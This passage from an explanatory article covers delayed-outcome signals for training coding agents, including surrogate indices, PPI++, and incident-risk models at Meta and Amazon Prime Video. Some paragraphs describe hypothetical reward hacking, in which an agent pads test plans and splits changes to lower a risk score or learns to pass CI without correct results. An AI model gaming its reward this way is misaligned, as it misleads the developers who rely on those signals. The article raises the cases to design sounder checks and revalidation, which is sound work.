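Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis, with the surrogate index as a secondary check, when the matured outcomes are a random sample and contain enough events. The index can still be a good basis for launch decisions, where only the sign of the effect matters. In simulated portfolios of 200 small experiments, it cut the losses from wrong decisions by 52%, compared with 12% for PPI++. But when a tenth of the experiments had effects opposite to those the surrogate predicted, harmful launches based on the index rose from 0.23 to 3.16 per portfolio, an increase that matters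 more for payment code than for a recommendation feed.

### Models that predict incidents

Some companies use matured outcomes to build a better fast signal. They train a model on past changes, labeled by whether each caused an incident, and use it to score each new change before release. The score is a learned surrogate, so, like CI, it depends on the surrogacy condition.

Meta's version is the diff risk score, described by Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. A diff is Meta's name for a proposed change. The first model was a logistic regression on about a dozen facts, such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them and whether they had been involved in earlier incidents. Abreu and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on past diffs so that the score could also take account of the code. On historical data, the models would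 have caught these shares of severe incidents:

| Share of diffs held back | Logistic regression | Best fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

(The last column multiplies the published ratios by the regression's results.)

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs at random would catch the same percentage of outages, so the scores are useful as a gate. But they would make poor labels for single changes. At two outages per thousand diffs, 10,000 diffs would cause 20 outages. Holding back the riskiest thousand would catch eight or nine of them, and more than 99% of the diffs held back would be harmless.

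*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports much more accurate predictions at Amazon's Prime Video. The team linked incident reports to the commits responsible, which gave them 149 risky commits and 2,831 others. Their best model used only features of the change itself, such as its complexity and style violations. Its recall was 0.788 and its precision 0.926, so it caught about 117 of the risky commits and raised about nine false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with a few examples, caught almost as many but raised over 600 false alarms. Including the size of the change did not improve the best model, which is a reason to be wary of rewarding agents for small pull requests.

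These results may not carry over to live use. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation without separating the commits by date, so the model could be trained on later commits and tested on earlier ones, possibly from the same incident. They plan to test it on live events next. One in 20 commits in the data is risky, in line with Prime Video's estimate that about 5% of its commits lead to incidents. If only two in a thousand commits were risky and the model's error rates stayed the same, about a third of its alarms would be right.

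Kurup and colleagues also expect their features to work for AI-generated code, because complexity and style describe a change regardless of who wrote it. This assumes that the surrogacy condition holds. The condition would fail if an agent wrote simple, tidy code with faults that people rarely make. The study didn't compare agents' changes with people's.

A third study, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models*, uses the name "FAANGCompany" for the company it studied, though its authors list Meta as their employer. The figure of two outages per thousand changes comes from this study. To show engineers why a change had received a high score, Liu and colleagues highlighted the blocks of code that the model attended to most. The top two blocks included the cause of the outage in 54% of cases, and checking them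 meant reading 26% of the changed lines. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 26 changes. Of 55 pieces of feedback from users, 48 were negative, often because the tool had highlighted test files or routine code.

The same tool shows engineers ways to lower a change's risk, such as writing a fuller test plan or submitting smaller changes. An engineer who follows this advice may well find a fault while doing so. An agent rewarded for a low score could pad the test plan and split the change without fixing anything, so it is safer to use a risk score to gate changes than to reward the agent.

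These models learn from outcomes that can take weeks to arrive, but those outcomes come from changes that other people wrote. Cognition's bug finder was also trained on other people's past changes, whose bugs were found later. Training an agent on the delayed outcomes of its own changes is harder, because the agent will have been updated by the time they arrive. It may be more practical to retrain the risk model as outcomes arrive and use its predictions as provisional labels for the agent's claims.

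### Checking the signal again, and the cost

A developer can keep one signal out of the reward and use it as a check. Suppose the shop recalculates every customer's tax each night but never rewards the agent for the result. If CI pass rates climb while the recalculation finds as many errors as before, training has taught the agent to pass CI without getting the tax right more often. The check takes few resources to run, but the developer gives up a good training signal. The check is also no longer independent if the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints, because the chosen agent was then selected partly for doing well on it. Like any fast signal, it misses harms that take a long time to appear.

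Randomised holdouts measure the slow outcome directly. For an optional feature, the shop can keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for 90 days and compare the groups. Engineers must maintain both versions during that time, and customers in the holdout miss any improvement. A holdout would be indefensible for the tax fix, because the shop would be knowingly overcharging the customers in it.

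To compare agents, the developer can freeze one checkpoint, give it a random tenth of the tasks for a quarter and follow its changes for 90 days. This avoids the mismatch between old outcomes and a new agent, but the frozen agent may do worse work than its successors all quarter. Investigating 500 randomly chosen changes at the end of their windows would also provide the random sample that PPI needs, but would take engineers 1,000 hours if each investigation took two hours.

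Because a signal can lose its value, the developer should also repeat the original validation as new outcomes mature. Tripuraneni and colleagues, who learned how to weight early signals from 307 past tests at Google, assume that the true effects in all experiments come from the same distribution. They found no significant evidence against this in their data but acknowledge that the method may fail where conditions change a lot. Training an agent on a signal is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so a developer has less reason to assume that the distribution stays the same.

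Revalidation can catch a large decline with fairly few changes. If the share of passed changes that are safe falls from 95% to 88%, the developer needs about 245 matured changes from each version of the agent to detect it. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 8,100 from each, and a team that ships a thousand changes a year would need more than eight years to ship that many. Even for the large decline, that team would need about three months to ship enough changes and another three for the last of them to mature. By then, at Cursor's pace, the agent in training would be roughly 880 checkpoints ahead of the one that wrote the first of those changes.
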